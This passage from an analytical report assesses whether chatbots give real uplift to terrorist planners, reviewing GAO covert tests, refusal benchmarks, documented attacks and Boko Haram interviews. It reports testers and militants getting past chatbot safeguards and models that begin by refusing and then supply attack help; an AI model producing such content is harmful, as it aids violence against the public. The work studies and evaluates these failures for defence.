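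All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the tests. Google noted GAO had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also objected to the comparison between models (FedScoop, 2026, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*). GAO could check the claims of improvement by repeating the tests on current models.

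In its reply, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy, as Brinsa reports. Yet GAO got a viable plan from ChatGPT. Either those three answers were enough, or the investigators assembled much of the plan from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable. In the second case, a company could not fix the problem by judging each answer separately.

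### What the GAO measured

The tests measured access. They showed that people who kept trying could get information that the companies had meant to withhold.

The evidence on speed is weaker. GAO's statement that the chatbots did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months is plausible, but no second team did the same work with a search engine for comparison. GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, left out that caution when she said that a terrorist could log on and have a "concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. The investigators were professionals who had prepared for the task, and a beginner might take longer or give up.

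GAO could have added a control group at little cost by giving the same scenarios to similar investigators with a search engine and asking the same experts to grade both sets of plans without knowing which was which. The time the second team needed to produce plans of the same quality would have shown how much time the chatbots saved. The result would have been much less alarming if that team had needed two days rather than three weeks.

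GAO concluded that its staff could have caused grave harm if they had been malicious and had carried out the plans. That condition assumes most of the steps in the chain model. The investigators did not have to obtain everything the plans required, keep the work secret from people around them or act under stress. The tests therefore can't show how much the plans would have raised anyone's chance of a successful attack.

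### Two larger tests of what chatbots will answer

Tech Against Terrorism, the online watchdog, tested many more models but asked each question only once. It sent almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models and announced the results in July in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, a model began by refusing but then supplied the content, so a researcher who read only the opening lines would have recorded a refusal rate of 72%.

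In the tests for *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), researchers did not try to get around the chatbots' safeguards or ask again after a refusal. Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, therefore treats every figure as a lower bound. Compliance varied widely with how the researchers presented a request, even when its technical content stayed the same.

The figures are a lower bound for what these 27 models would do if someone pressed them, but not for what a typical user would get. Only four of the models were closed, the other 23 were open-weight, and the average gives a little-used model as much weight as ChatGPT. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, leaving out these two would lower the share of responses that were not full refusals from 43% to about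 39%, so they account for little of the result.

Unlike most compliance tests, the benchmark compared the models' answers with what is on the internet, which is better than only counting refusals. According to Hadley, an automated agent ran equivalent web searches for each prompt and collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graders then assessed what the model had added. On questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the searches found, and nine gave answers that were both accurate and detailed enough to act on.

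But the graders compared two sets of documents, and nobody used either set to do anything. The benchmark measured how much better the material was, not how much better a person would do with it, which is how randomised trials define uplift. The number of models that gave "at least one" such answer also depends on how many questions the researchers asked. Hadley describes checks on accuracy only for the most technical categories, so a confident but wrong answer in another category might have counted as help.

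The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested 10 popular chatbots with CNN in November and December 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They analysed 720 responses and found that the chatbots helped about 75% of the time. Eight of the 10 helped in more than half of their responses.

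The users in this test signalled an interest in violence before they asked for help, according to Security Management. They sometimes asked for ordinary information that a chatbot would rightly give to almost anyone else. The test is therefore better evidence that chatbots miss warning signs than that their answers were hard to find elsewhere. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that Claude refused to give actionable help in 49 of 72 cases, and also questions the test's scope and statistical rigour. In one refusal, Claude cited the pattern of the user's earlier questions, which shows that a chatbot can take the whole conversation into account.

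The analysis includes four responses from each chatbot in each scenario, and those four were probably similar. If all 72 of Claude's responses were independent, its refusal rate of 68% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If the four responses in a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would in effect have only 18 results for Claude, and the margin would be about 22 points. Small differences between chatbots in this test are therefore weak evidence that one refuses more often than another.

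The table shows how much the result depends on what the researchers counted.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result | Comparison with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Platforms that gave enough information to plan an attack | 4 of 4 | None |
| CNN and CCDH | Responses that gave actionable help | About 75% of 720 | None |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Responses that gave usable help beyond a web search | About a third of almost 2,500 | Graders compared the material |
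| OpenAI, reviewing the GAO's test | ChatGPT responses that fell short of its policy | 3 of 325 | None |

The gap between 1% and 100% comes partly from different models and questions, but mostly from different definitions. None of these figures is the probability that a chatbot would make an attack succeed.

### The argument that the information was already public

In 1997 the US Justice Department told Congress that anyone who wanted instructions for making a bomb could easily get them from books, libraries and the internet. Some people now make a similar argument about chatbots, that a jailbreak only reveals what a search would find. GAO's remark that the information was not new seems to support this.

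The Justice Department found that people who planned attacks often owned such material. The information helped some of the people who got it, even though it was easy to get. The department thought Congress could constitutionally ban spreading instructions in some circumstances, such as when the person spreading them intended to help with a crime. Congress passed a law of this kind in 1999.

Even when every fact in its answer is already public, a chatbot can also help by doing work that the user would otherwise have to do. It can gather scattered pieces of information and put them in order, as GAO's investigators saw, and it can translate a source that the user cannot read. It can also fit general information to one person's circumstances and answer follow-up questions, which a book cannot do.

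Controlled trials can test the argument that public information is as useful as a chatbot's answer, because their control groups have the internet. If the argument were right, the groups with and without a chatbot should do equally well. They did in RAND's planning trial, which used chatbots from 2023. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, however, novices with newer models did much better on written questions than novices with only the internet. Active Site found no such gap in practical laboratory work. The argument is therefore wrong about written answers from recent models, but nobody has yet shown that it is wrong about practical results.

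Hadley objects that the argument assumes help would come as a single answer that makes someone able to carry out an attack. He thinks small contributions add up over a long conversation, as a chatbot corrects a misunderstanding, settles a doubt or treats the project as serious. This fits what is known about people who give up. But contributions add up only if they remove something that would have stopped the planner, and mistakes can also add up over a long conversation.

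Hadley also discusses a sceptical article in the same journal, *CTC Sentinel*, which argued that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. He accepts nearly all its reasoning. Efficiency can still matter a great deal for someone who would have persisted for five weeks but not for twenty, though it matters much less for someone whose plan is simple or who can't get the materials.

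How reassuring the availability argument is depends on what has held attackers back. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that extremists' limited capability has historically constrained mass-casualty attacks more than their motivation has. If so, making public information easier to use could be dangerous. In the American datasets, early detection stopped most known plots, but the datasets omit nearly everyone who gave up because a task looked too hard.

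### Wrong answers and who can spot them

GAO found mistakes in the plans it obtained. Mascaro reports that one chatbot put roads in the wrong place, and Brinsa reports that another proposed a date when nothing was happening at the location it had chosen. Anyone could catch these errors by visiting the place or checking a calendar. Errors in technical instructions are harder to find. GAO relied on specialists to judge that part of the plans, and a planner working alone would have none to ask.

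Novices can't reliably recognise a wrong answer unless they already know much of what they are asking. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study were often wrong even when they felt completely sure. Asking a second chatbot helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake, and models trained on similar text may well make it. The surest check is to try the instructions, which takes time and materials and may attract attention.

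Even a low error rate matters when a task has many essential steps. If a plan depends on ten instructions and a chatbot gets each one right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Someone trained well enough to catch and correct half the errors would get a fully correct plan 60% of the time, and someone who caught eight in ten would get one 82% of the time. The same chatbot is therefore much more useful to someone who already has some expertise, as Anthropic's exercises with experts also suggested.

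This example assumes that one error ruins the plan. Some errors don't matter, like the imprecise metal part that worked in the lasers Collins studied. Others may cause a plan to fail in a way that injures the planner or people nearby. Wrong answers are an unreliable safeguard, especially since newer models give fewer of them.

A model may also give worse answers once someone has bypassed or removed its safeguards, so its ordinary test scores may overstate how much a jailbreak helps. Researchers would need to test the answers people get after bypassing the safeguards, and have people without expertise choose which ones to rely on.

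### What imperfect safeguards achieve

Safeguards can still be useful even though the GAO's tests suggest that someone determined can get past them. They can stop planners who don't know how to bypass them, and they can delay or deter others or give a company more time to detect them.

GAO's investigators spent less than 12 hours on each platform, including the time it took to get around safeguards, whereas GAO thinks a chatbot can save weeks. Refusals also slowed volunteers in RAND's and OpenAI's trials, and some of RAND's volunteers gave up on the chatbot and went back to searching the internet.

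Those volunteers also show how refusals can deter people. A paid investigator has good reason to keep trying after the fiftieth refusal, but a teenager who is angry one evening may give up. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for help with an attack. If 70 stop at the first refusal and don't look elsewhere, the safeguards have kept most of them from getting help, even if the other 30 all get through. A test in which the testers never give up can't measure this effect. Researchers could estimate it by setting a chatbot to refuse a harmless request and recording how many volunteers give up trying to get an answer.

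Whether deterrence prevents attacks depends on whom the safeguards deter. People who persist through refusals may also be the ones who would persist through the rest of a plot. If so, the safeguards mostly deter people who were unlikely to succeed anyway. But an encouraging chatbot might have kept these less persistent people going, so refusals may matter most for them.

Detection may be the most valuable of the three, because getting past safeguards usually leaves a record of failed attempts. According to FedScoop, one company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had led to refusals and another third to something less harmful. Few ordinary users would get about a hundred refusals on related subjects, so a company that looked at the whole account would have had a strong sign of misuse, even if most of the individual messages seemed harmless.

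A company can gain more by limiting repeated attempts early than by slightly improving its chatbot's refusal rate. If each response independently had a 1% chance of being a serious lapse, close to the rate in OpenAI's review, a user who sent 325 prompts would have a 96% chance of getting at least one. Suspending the account after 50 prompts would cut that chance to about 39%. The real numbers would differ because lapses are not independent and a banned user may open another account.

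In GAO's tests, one company suspended the covert account only after the testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day, according to Brinsa. GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions. A late suspension does not remove a plan that the user has already copied, but it could still help prevent an attack if the company also told the police while the planner was making preparations.

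Students, journalists, novelists and safety engineers ask about dangerous subjects for good reasons, and stricter safeguards that block more attack planners will usually block more of these users too. This is another reason to look at patterns across an account, because a hundred refused requests are much better evidence of a problem than one such question.

### When the alternative is a model without safeguards

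Safeguards on ChatGPT or Claude cannot delay, deter or detect someone who privately runs an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, like the two in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. Jailbreaking a leading closed model gives that person only the capabilities missing from the best open model they can use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner has a 5% chance of completing a task with a search engine, 8% with an unprotected open-weight model and 10% with a jailbroken closed one. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would lower the chance by five percentage points for planners who went back to searching, but by only two for those who switched to the open model. The average reduction would be 4.4 points if one in five planners switched to the open model and 2.6 if four in five did.

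Hadley argues that an unprotected model on private hardware is close to an ideal technology for terrorists because it is cheap, adaptable and hard to observe. Small models fit this description, but the most capable open-weight models are too large for a home computer. He acknowledges this practical barrier, which would disappear if somebody offered a version without safeguards as an online service. A planner using such a service would again depend on a company that might keep records, though it might not cooperate with the police.

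Open-weight models vary in safety while their safeguards are in place. In the benchmark, Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest along with Claude, and Tech Against Terrorism found that whether a model was open or closed did not explain its ranking. A developer's work on refusals therefore protects against people who use an open model unaltered. It offers much less protection against those who alter the model or download a version that someone else has altered.

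Hadley does not want governments to ban open-weight models, which many organisations use for privacy, cost and control. He wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results, and he knows of no major open-weight release that has included such a test. If a highly capable model's safeguards are easy to remove, he suggests a controlled release or none. He also wants companies that host models to check customers who run versions without safeguards at scale. These checks would not affect copies people already have, but they could make the most capable unprotected models harder to use.

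## Chatbots in documented plots by individuals and small cells

Volunteers and covert testers are not planning real attacks, so researchers also need to study real plots. Police statements, court papers and seized devices show that some planners ask chatbots for help, but rarely show how much the answers helped them. In four well-known attacks from 2025, the public evidence that the attackers used AI is much stronger than the evidence that it changed what they could do.

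### Counting plots that involved AI

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has collected cases of violent plots in Europe and North America in which planners used generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Its paper *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026) covers plots where AI played a part in the operation itself and excludes propaganda, which many extremists already make with AI.

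ICCT has identified "at least eleven" plots since the beginning of 2025 but analyses twelve, and it does not explain the difference in its introduction. The most likely explanation is that the twelfth plot is older, since ICCT applies the starting date only to the eleven. It may instead have added a case late without updating the earlier figure. With so small a sample, one plot more or less makes little difference.

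ICCT describes the twelve plots as "supported by AI chatbots" and considers AI a growing part of terrorist activity. But the collection can't show how much AI mattered, because it includes no plots without AI for comparison. The evidence in a single case can also be thin. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", which could mean anything from one question to months of detailed advice.

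In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) drew on their own database of that year's cases to describe three ways planners used AI. Planners tried to fill gaps in their knowledge, made pictures of their planned attacks, and refined their tactics in conversation with chatbots. They mostly used freely available products, much as earlier plotters had used forums and messaging apps.

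Broekaert and Webber describe the benefits "as perceived by perpetrators", who can be wrong about them. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article in *CTC Sentinel*, borrows the term "false affordance" from design theory for something a tool appears to offer but doesn't. A chatbot's confident wrong answer is a false affordance for a planner who trusts it, but a database that records why people turned to AI would still list it as a benefit.

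Tech Against Terrorism keeps a longer list, with more than 30 public cases of operational use by July 2026, according to an announcement carried by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime prevention congress. The table compares the two published totals with counts of all attacks and plots, whether or not they involved AI. The American count comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), which draws on public reporting and the institute's own monitoring of extremists online.

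| Who counted | Where and when | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT | Europe and North America, since January 2025 | Plots involving generative AI | At least 11 |
| Tech Against Terrorism | International, up to July 2026 | Public cases of operational AI use | More than 30 |
| ISD | United States, 2025 | All attacks and disrupted plots | 74 |
| Europol | European Union, 2025 | All attacks, including foiled and failed ones | 45 |

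The two AI totals probably include many of the same plots, so they can't be added together or treated as independent confirmation. ICCT's total is smaller, as expected given that it covers a smaller area.

Even if all of ICCT's eleven plots had taken place in 2025, they would be only 9% of the 119 incidents that ISD and Europol counted that year. The true share of planners who used a chatbot is almost certainly higher, since many people use one for everyday questions and most use by planners presumably goes unnoticed or unreported. If 40% of planners used a chatbot and investigators mentioned it in one such case out of five, the recorded share would be 8%. If investigators then began to mention it twice as often, the recorded share would double even if planners' use stayed the same.

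This makes it hard to interpret the "surge" in Broekaert and Webber's title. Three months earlier, Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, had described adoption as relatively slow and mainly a way to improve what terrorists were already doing. Both descriptions can be right, because a rise from almost nothing can be steep while the total is still small. Broekaert also does not treat more frequent use as proof that terrorism has been transformed. In a Hudson Institute article, Broekaert and Clarke criticise analysts for presuming that whatever a new technology makes possible will fundamentally change terrorism.

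Some counts also use a broad definition of AI. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a study by the Middle East Media Research Institute that counts the January 2025 New Orleans attack as one of three high-profile incidents involving AI. The device the FBI described publicly in that case was a pair of smart glasses with a camera, and wearing those is very different from getting advice from a chatbot.

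### Las Vegas, January 2025

On New Year's Day 2025, an active-duty US Army Special Forces soldier shot himself in a rented vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, moments before the vehicle exploded. Nobody else died, and seven people had minor injuries.

Police released some of his questions to ChatGPT a week later. He had looked for guidance on explosives and on evading the police, according to ASIS International, a security industry body. At least one question was only about what the law allowed. The local sheriff called the use of AI a "game-changer".

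OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. If that is accurate, he got answers without a jailbreak, perhaps because many of his questions looked ordinary individually. But OpenAI had an interest in describing the answers as harmless, and only the full conversation could confirm its account.

He also had nearly two decades of military service and the money and freedom to get what he wanted. ChatGPT may have saved him some time. His questions show what he wanted to know, but not which answers he relied on or whether he could have managed without them. Despite his training and the chatbot, the attack did much less harm than many attacks by people who had neither.

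### Palm Springs, May 2025

A 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025, killing himself and injuring four others. He objected to people having children.

The main public evidence that the bomber used AI comes from a federal complaint against a second man. Prosecutors cited records from an unnamed AI chat application to show that the bomber had researched explosives. They did not describe the application's replies, so the complaint does not show whether it refused any of his requests or, if it did, whether he got around the refusal.

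Prosecutors alleged that the second man had sent the bomber materials and stayed at the bomber's home for about two weeks, during which they experimented together. The second man died in custody in June 2025, so these claims were never tested at trial. The bomber's father told reporters that his son had been building home-made devices since childhood.

If the allegations were true, the bomber had practical experience, materials and an accomplice as well as a chatbot, and nobody can separate the chatbot's contribution from the rest. Because he had an accomplice, who did not give him away, the case also doesn't fit the idea that chatbots replace accomplices.

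### Pirkkala, May 2025

Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. *AI at the Centre* (Baumgartner, 2025) reports that the boy had emailed a manifesto to a newspaper just beforehand and deliberately chosen girls.

ChatGPT reportedly helped the boy write the manifesto. Because half of it dealt with planning and carrying out the attack, GNET inferred that the chatbot "might have played a role" in shaping his approach. ASIS International's later summary, which also draws on GNET's analysis, states as fact that he "spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and operational plan". That may well be correct, but refining a plan with a chatbot can mean improving only its wording.

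Neither account mentions a jailbreak. A request for help with writing can look harmless, so the safeguards may not have detected what the text was for.

A stabbing requires no technical skill or hard-to-get materials, so by the 1/p rule, advice could barely have raised the boy's chance of carrying it out. If ChatGPT made a difference, it was more likely by keeping him interested during months of preparation, or by helping him produce a manifesto that made the attack feel important. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) quotes his wish to do something "significant" and "exciting". He allegedly shared the manifesto in WhatsApp groups, recorded the attack on Snapchat and asked someone to save the video, which suggests he wanted an audience that a chatbot could not provide.

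His motive affects whether the case belongs in terrorism statistics. Baumgartner considers him a misogynist extremist, while an EU document that Cook cites gives no political motive. Europol keeps no figures on this kind of nihilistic violence because countries define it differently and often treat it as ordinary crime. A database of AI-related plots may therefore include attacks missing from the official totals, which is another reason to treat the 9% as a rough comparison.

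### Delhi, November 2025

The deadliest of the four attacks was a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi on November 10, 2025, which killed more than a dozen people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion.

The word "research" doesn't show whether ChatGPT refused, repeated something harmless or was jailbroken, and outsiders can't tell without the conversations. The finding also comes from an organisation that wants companies to strengthen their safeguards. That is no reason to reject it, but police or court records would be better evidence.

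The cell had far more to draw on than a chatbot. Indian police described a network that included several doctors, and shortly before the attack they had arrested some of its members and seized a large store of explosive material. Indian media reported that a handler abroad had sent one member instructional videos. Given its educated members, materials and human instructor, the cell might have gained little from ChatGPT, but the known facts are also consistent with it using ChatGPT to check what the instructor taught.

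Even the outcome is hard to interpret. Some early accounts from investigators suggested that the driver had panicked after the arrests, while India's National Investigation Agency later called him a suicide bomber. If he acted in haste, the attack was not the one the cell had planned, and the number of deaths is a poor measure of the quality of any advice the cell received.

### Why use does not prove uplift

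More than a billion people use chatbots, so some attackers will be among them even if chatbots are useless for planning attacks. Suppose that 60 of 100 planners use a chatbot, and that 30% of planners succeed whether or not they use one. There would be 30 successful attacks, 18 of them by chatbot users. A journalist could correctly report that AI featured in 60% of successful attacks, although chatbots did not raise the success rate.

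Age can also create a misleading pattern. Cook reports that around a third of the people arrested in the EU on suspicion of terrorism in 2025 were under 18. Teenagers have grown up asking software for help, so if plotters are getting younger, more of them will use chatbots whether or not chatbots make them more dangerous. Comparing plotters who use chatbots with those who don't would partly mean comparing teenagers with adults.

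National trends don't settle whether AI has contributed to attacks either. ISD's total for the United States rose by 27% in 2025, from about 58 incidents to 74, and the number of people killed roughly quadrupled to 50, including 14 in a single vehicle attack in New Orleans. AI spread quickly in the United States that year, but it also spread in Europe, where Europol's total fell from 58 attacks to 45.

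Many records, such as the police files from the Florida and Brazil referrals, contain the user's questions but not the chatbot's answers. A question alone is evidence of intent, but not evidence that the chatbot made the user more capable of carrying out an attack. In the Las Vegas case, the public learned about the chatbot's answers mainly from a company statement.

The largest gap in the documented cases is the people who never became one. Suppose that 200 people ask a chatbot to help with an attack. Refusals stop 120 of them, another 60 get answers but lose interest, and 20 go on to attempt something. An investigator who studied only those 20 would find that the chatbot had answered all of them, and might conclude that safeguards never work, even though they stopped most of the people who asked.

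Press reports and databases often overlook these problems. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, labels the role of AI "pivotal" because chatbots supplied information and attacks followed. That sequence does not show that the attacks depended on the chatbots, just as looking up a route on a road map does not make the map pivotal to an attack. The entry's text is AI-generated and relies on a press article.

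*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* concludes from case studies that the technology so far offers "efficiency gains rather than novel capabilities". That is a fair description of the known cases, but sceptics can read too much into them. The cases can't rule out uplift any more than they can prove it. Someone who used a private model and deleted the conversations would appear in the records as having planned without AI.

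### The view of Britain's independent reviewer

Jonathan Hall's annual report to the British Parliament, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), focuses on AI. Hall is the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer the government appoints to examine how its terrorism laws work. He is sure that terrorists will exploit generative AI and considers seven kinds of harm that could result.

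Computer Weekly quotes his view that a suitable chatbot could help with attack planning by making complex instructions more accessible and giving technical advice that would once have required contact with a human specialist. But he thinks the gains "may be incremental rather than dramatic", and more relevant to lone attackers than to organised groups.

That fits the four cases reasonably well. The Delhi cell had other people to teach it, and the Palm Springs bomber allegedly did too. The Pirkkala attacker had no such help, as far as published accounts show, but his attack required little teaching. Hall's argument suggests that a lone planner who attempts something difficult with no expert to ask would gain most. None of the four clearly fits that description, perhaps because such people usually fail or get caught before they become well known.

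Hall regards radicalisation by chatbots as the most difficult problem, ahead of technical advice. In the chain model, radicalisation affects intent and could increase the number of attempts even if each were no more likely to succeed. The Pirkkala case raises this possibility more than the question of skill. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* is more doubtful, and argues that people become terrorists through a complicated social process in which technology plays a part but is rarely the cause.

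Hall also observes that lone actors' behaviour can be hard to interpret, and that their online conversations don't always make it clearer. British police spent two years investigating the man who attacked a Liverpool hospital in 2021 before they concluded that his most likely motive was a grievance about his asylum claim. Given that difficulty, a few published questions to a chatbot are unlikely to establish what made an attack possible.

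### Evidence that could support a causal claim

For a single plot, the most useful evidence would be a complete, dated record of both sides of the conversation, alongside the planner's other reading, messages and preparations. If the record showed that he had been stuck for weeks, had searched elsewhere without success, and solved the problem the day after a chatbot explained his mistake, that would be strong evidence that the answer mattered. If he already had the same explanation in a downloaded manual, the case that the chatbot made a difference would be much weaker.

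Investigators could also ask specialists to check whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and ask someone of similar ability to the planner to look for the same information with an ordinary search engine. That search would provide, in a real case, the comparison that GAO's covert tests lacked. The planner's account would be less useful because defendants may want to blame a chatbot. Victims' families who are suing have a similar reason to blame it, and the company has a reason to argue the opposite.

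Hall warns that examining devices takes longer because they now store so much, and police who already have enough for a conviction have little reason to work out what the defendant learned from each source. They could still record in every case, including those where they found no AI use, whether the planner asked a chatbot for help, whether it answered, whether the answer was right and whether he acted on it.

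Records like these would let researchers compare plots that involved chatbots with similar plots that didn't. The comparison could reveal a very large effect fairly soon, but could miss a modest one for years. About half of the 119 American and European incidents in 2025 ended in an attack that was neither prevented by the authorities nor an outright failure, although ISD and Europol use different definitions. By the formula used for the laboratory trials, detecting a rise in that share from 50% to 60% would take about 385 plots in each group. At the 2025 rate, that is more than six years of cases, even if exactly half of all planners used a chatbot. Detecting a rise from 50% to 75% would take only about 55 plots in each group, or roughly a year of cases.

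Real planners choose whether to use a chatbot, so the comparison would also have to account for their age, their experience, the type of attack and whether they had human help. Otherwise, researchers might mistake the strengths or weaknesses of the people who chose to use a chatbot for effects of the chatbot.

AI companies hold the most important missing data because they can see requests that their models refused. If a company let independent researchers study anonymised records of planners it had reported to the police, the researchers could compare people who got answers with people who were refused and then stopped. The comparison would be imperfect, since models refuse some kinds of request more often than others and a refused user can go to another chatbot. But it would include some of the people who asked for help and never became a police case.

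## Organised armed groups: the Boko Haram interviews and the dispute over them

Most planners in the documented plots acted alone or in small cells and prepared a single attack. Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, attacks continually. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, published interviews with former members who said the movement had made chatbots part of its routine operations. Two months earlier, three British security researchers had found only limited evidence that generative AI makes terrorists significantly more capable. The former members mostly described faster and better ways of doing what the group already did, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Much of the remaining dispute is about how much those improvements matter.

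### Fifty-seven interviews

Boko Haram has two rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and a group known as JAS. Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the two factions in northeast Nigeria for *God has helped us, and so will AI*. She held 57 interviews, all face to face, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Juelich had studied Boko Haram for almost a decade, but she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust building.

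Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place and what period they cover. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, says she held them in summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mainly to 2023 and 2024, which is closer to the period the interviewees described. Juelich gives that period as 2023 to about mid-2025 in the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026). But ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. If that is true of all of them, they had only second-hand knowledge of anything later.

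Chatbots improved a lot between 2023 and 2025, so a claim that one solved a hard technical problem is easier to believe if it is about 2025.

### What the former members described

The interviewees said the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described uses before, during and after operations, including planning attacks, identifying captured equipment, fixing weapons, designing explosives, organising logistics, keeping activities secret and reviewing what had gone wrong.

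Both factions had reportedly set up specialist AI units. According to HSToday, these units managed paid subscriptions, questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. Most fighters could not use the chatbots themselves and had to pass questions up the ranks. Juelich explains that the factions rely heavily on coercion, don't trust their foot soldiers and restrict those soldiers' access to phones and the internet.

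Much of the groups' expertise came from outside. Former ISWAP members said foreign trainers, some linked to Islamic State, visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, bringing laptops and teaching commanders how to use chatbots and get around their safeguards. Between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters reportedly attended one session. Former JAS members said their faction had received training through different jihadist contacts.

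The clearest practical change was a shorter wait for advice. Juelich says that members who captured unfamiliar equipment used to ask contacts in Islamic State's network and then wait for a reply or for a trainer to visit, whereas a chatbot could answer at once.

Members also got wrong answers from the chatbots, had requests refused and lost accounts, though they described the refusals as manageable. One former commander told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But others told her that people had died in experiments after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. She could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or people had carried them out badly. The factions saw their shortage of technically skilled people as their main limitation.

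Interviewees described using chatbots only for conventional operations. Some were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties, and Juelich heard that leaders had discussed biological weapons, which seemed out of reach.

### Why an organised group may gain more than a lone planner

Lone planners usually lack several things at once. Boko Haram already has weapons, experienced fighters and territory where it can practise, so missing information is more likely to be what stops a particular project.

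Suppose a group has a 0.9 chance each of getting materials, staying undetected and carrying out the attack, but only a 0.3 chance of knowing how to do the task. If a chatbot doubles the 0.3 to 0.6, the group's chance of success rises from 22% to 44%. The same doubling would add less than three percentage points for a lone planner who had the lower chances from the first invented example at the other stages.

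A group that can practise also suffers less from bad advice. If six in ten of a chatbot's suggestions work, a planner with one attempt has a 60% chance of getting one that works, while a group that can test three independent suggestions has a 94% chance of finding at least one. The deaths in the camps show that such tests can kill, but a large group can survive losses that would end a small cell.

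Organisations can also keep what they learn. Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that Islamic State's weapons got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. An AI unit might soften such a loss, since survivors could ask a chatbot for any of the engineers' knowledge that can be put into words, but it could not replace their tacit knowledge.

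Small improvements still matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks, as CSIS notes. ISS's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* attributes more than 200 attacks and at least 500 deaths to ISWAP since the beginning of 2025. If chatbots had made those attacks 10% deadlier, about 45 of the deaths would be due to chatbots. The same increase would account for less than one of the six deaths from completed attacks in the EU in 2025.

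A chatbot may help ISWAP less than it helps a lone planner, who may have nobody to ask, because ISWAP could already consult Islamic State's network. Compared with the internet and that network, a chatbot may only provide advice sooner. Suppose a captured weapon is useful for a year and advice on maintaining it used to take a month to arrive. Immediate advice would extend the time the group could use it from 11 months to 12, or about 9%. The gain would be far larger for a weapon that nobody in the network understood.

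Large organisations also find new technology hard to absorb. Tricia Bacon of American University, who had recently been in Mogadishu, says in the same podcast that the Somali jihadist group al-Shabaab seems to be behind Boko Haram in using AI, though she acknowledges that she doesn't know everything the group is doing. American air strikes have made al-Shabaab wary of phones and the internet, and it is already busy spreading drone skills that some of its members learned in Yemen. The contrast suggests that groups with territory and experience don't necessarily adopt chatbots.

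### How much the interviews can establish

Interviews with insiders can reveal activity that outsiders would miss. In June 2025, GNET (2025) described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging, "with little sophistication", and cited a report that ISWAP used it to edit videos and written messages. Juelich's interviewees described much more extensive use by the same group in the same period. Fighters in a camp have little reason to advertise how they solve technical problems, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence against the interviewees' accounts.

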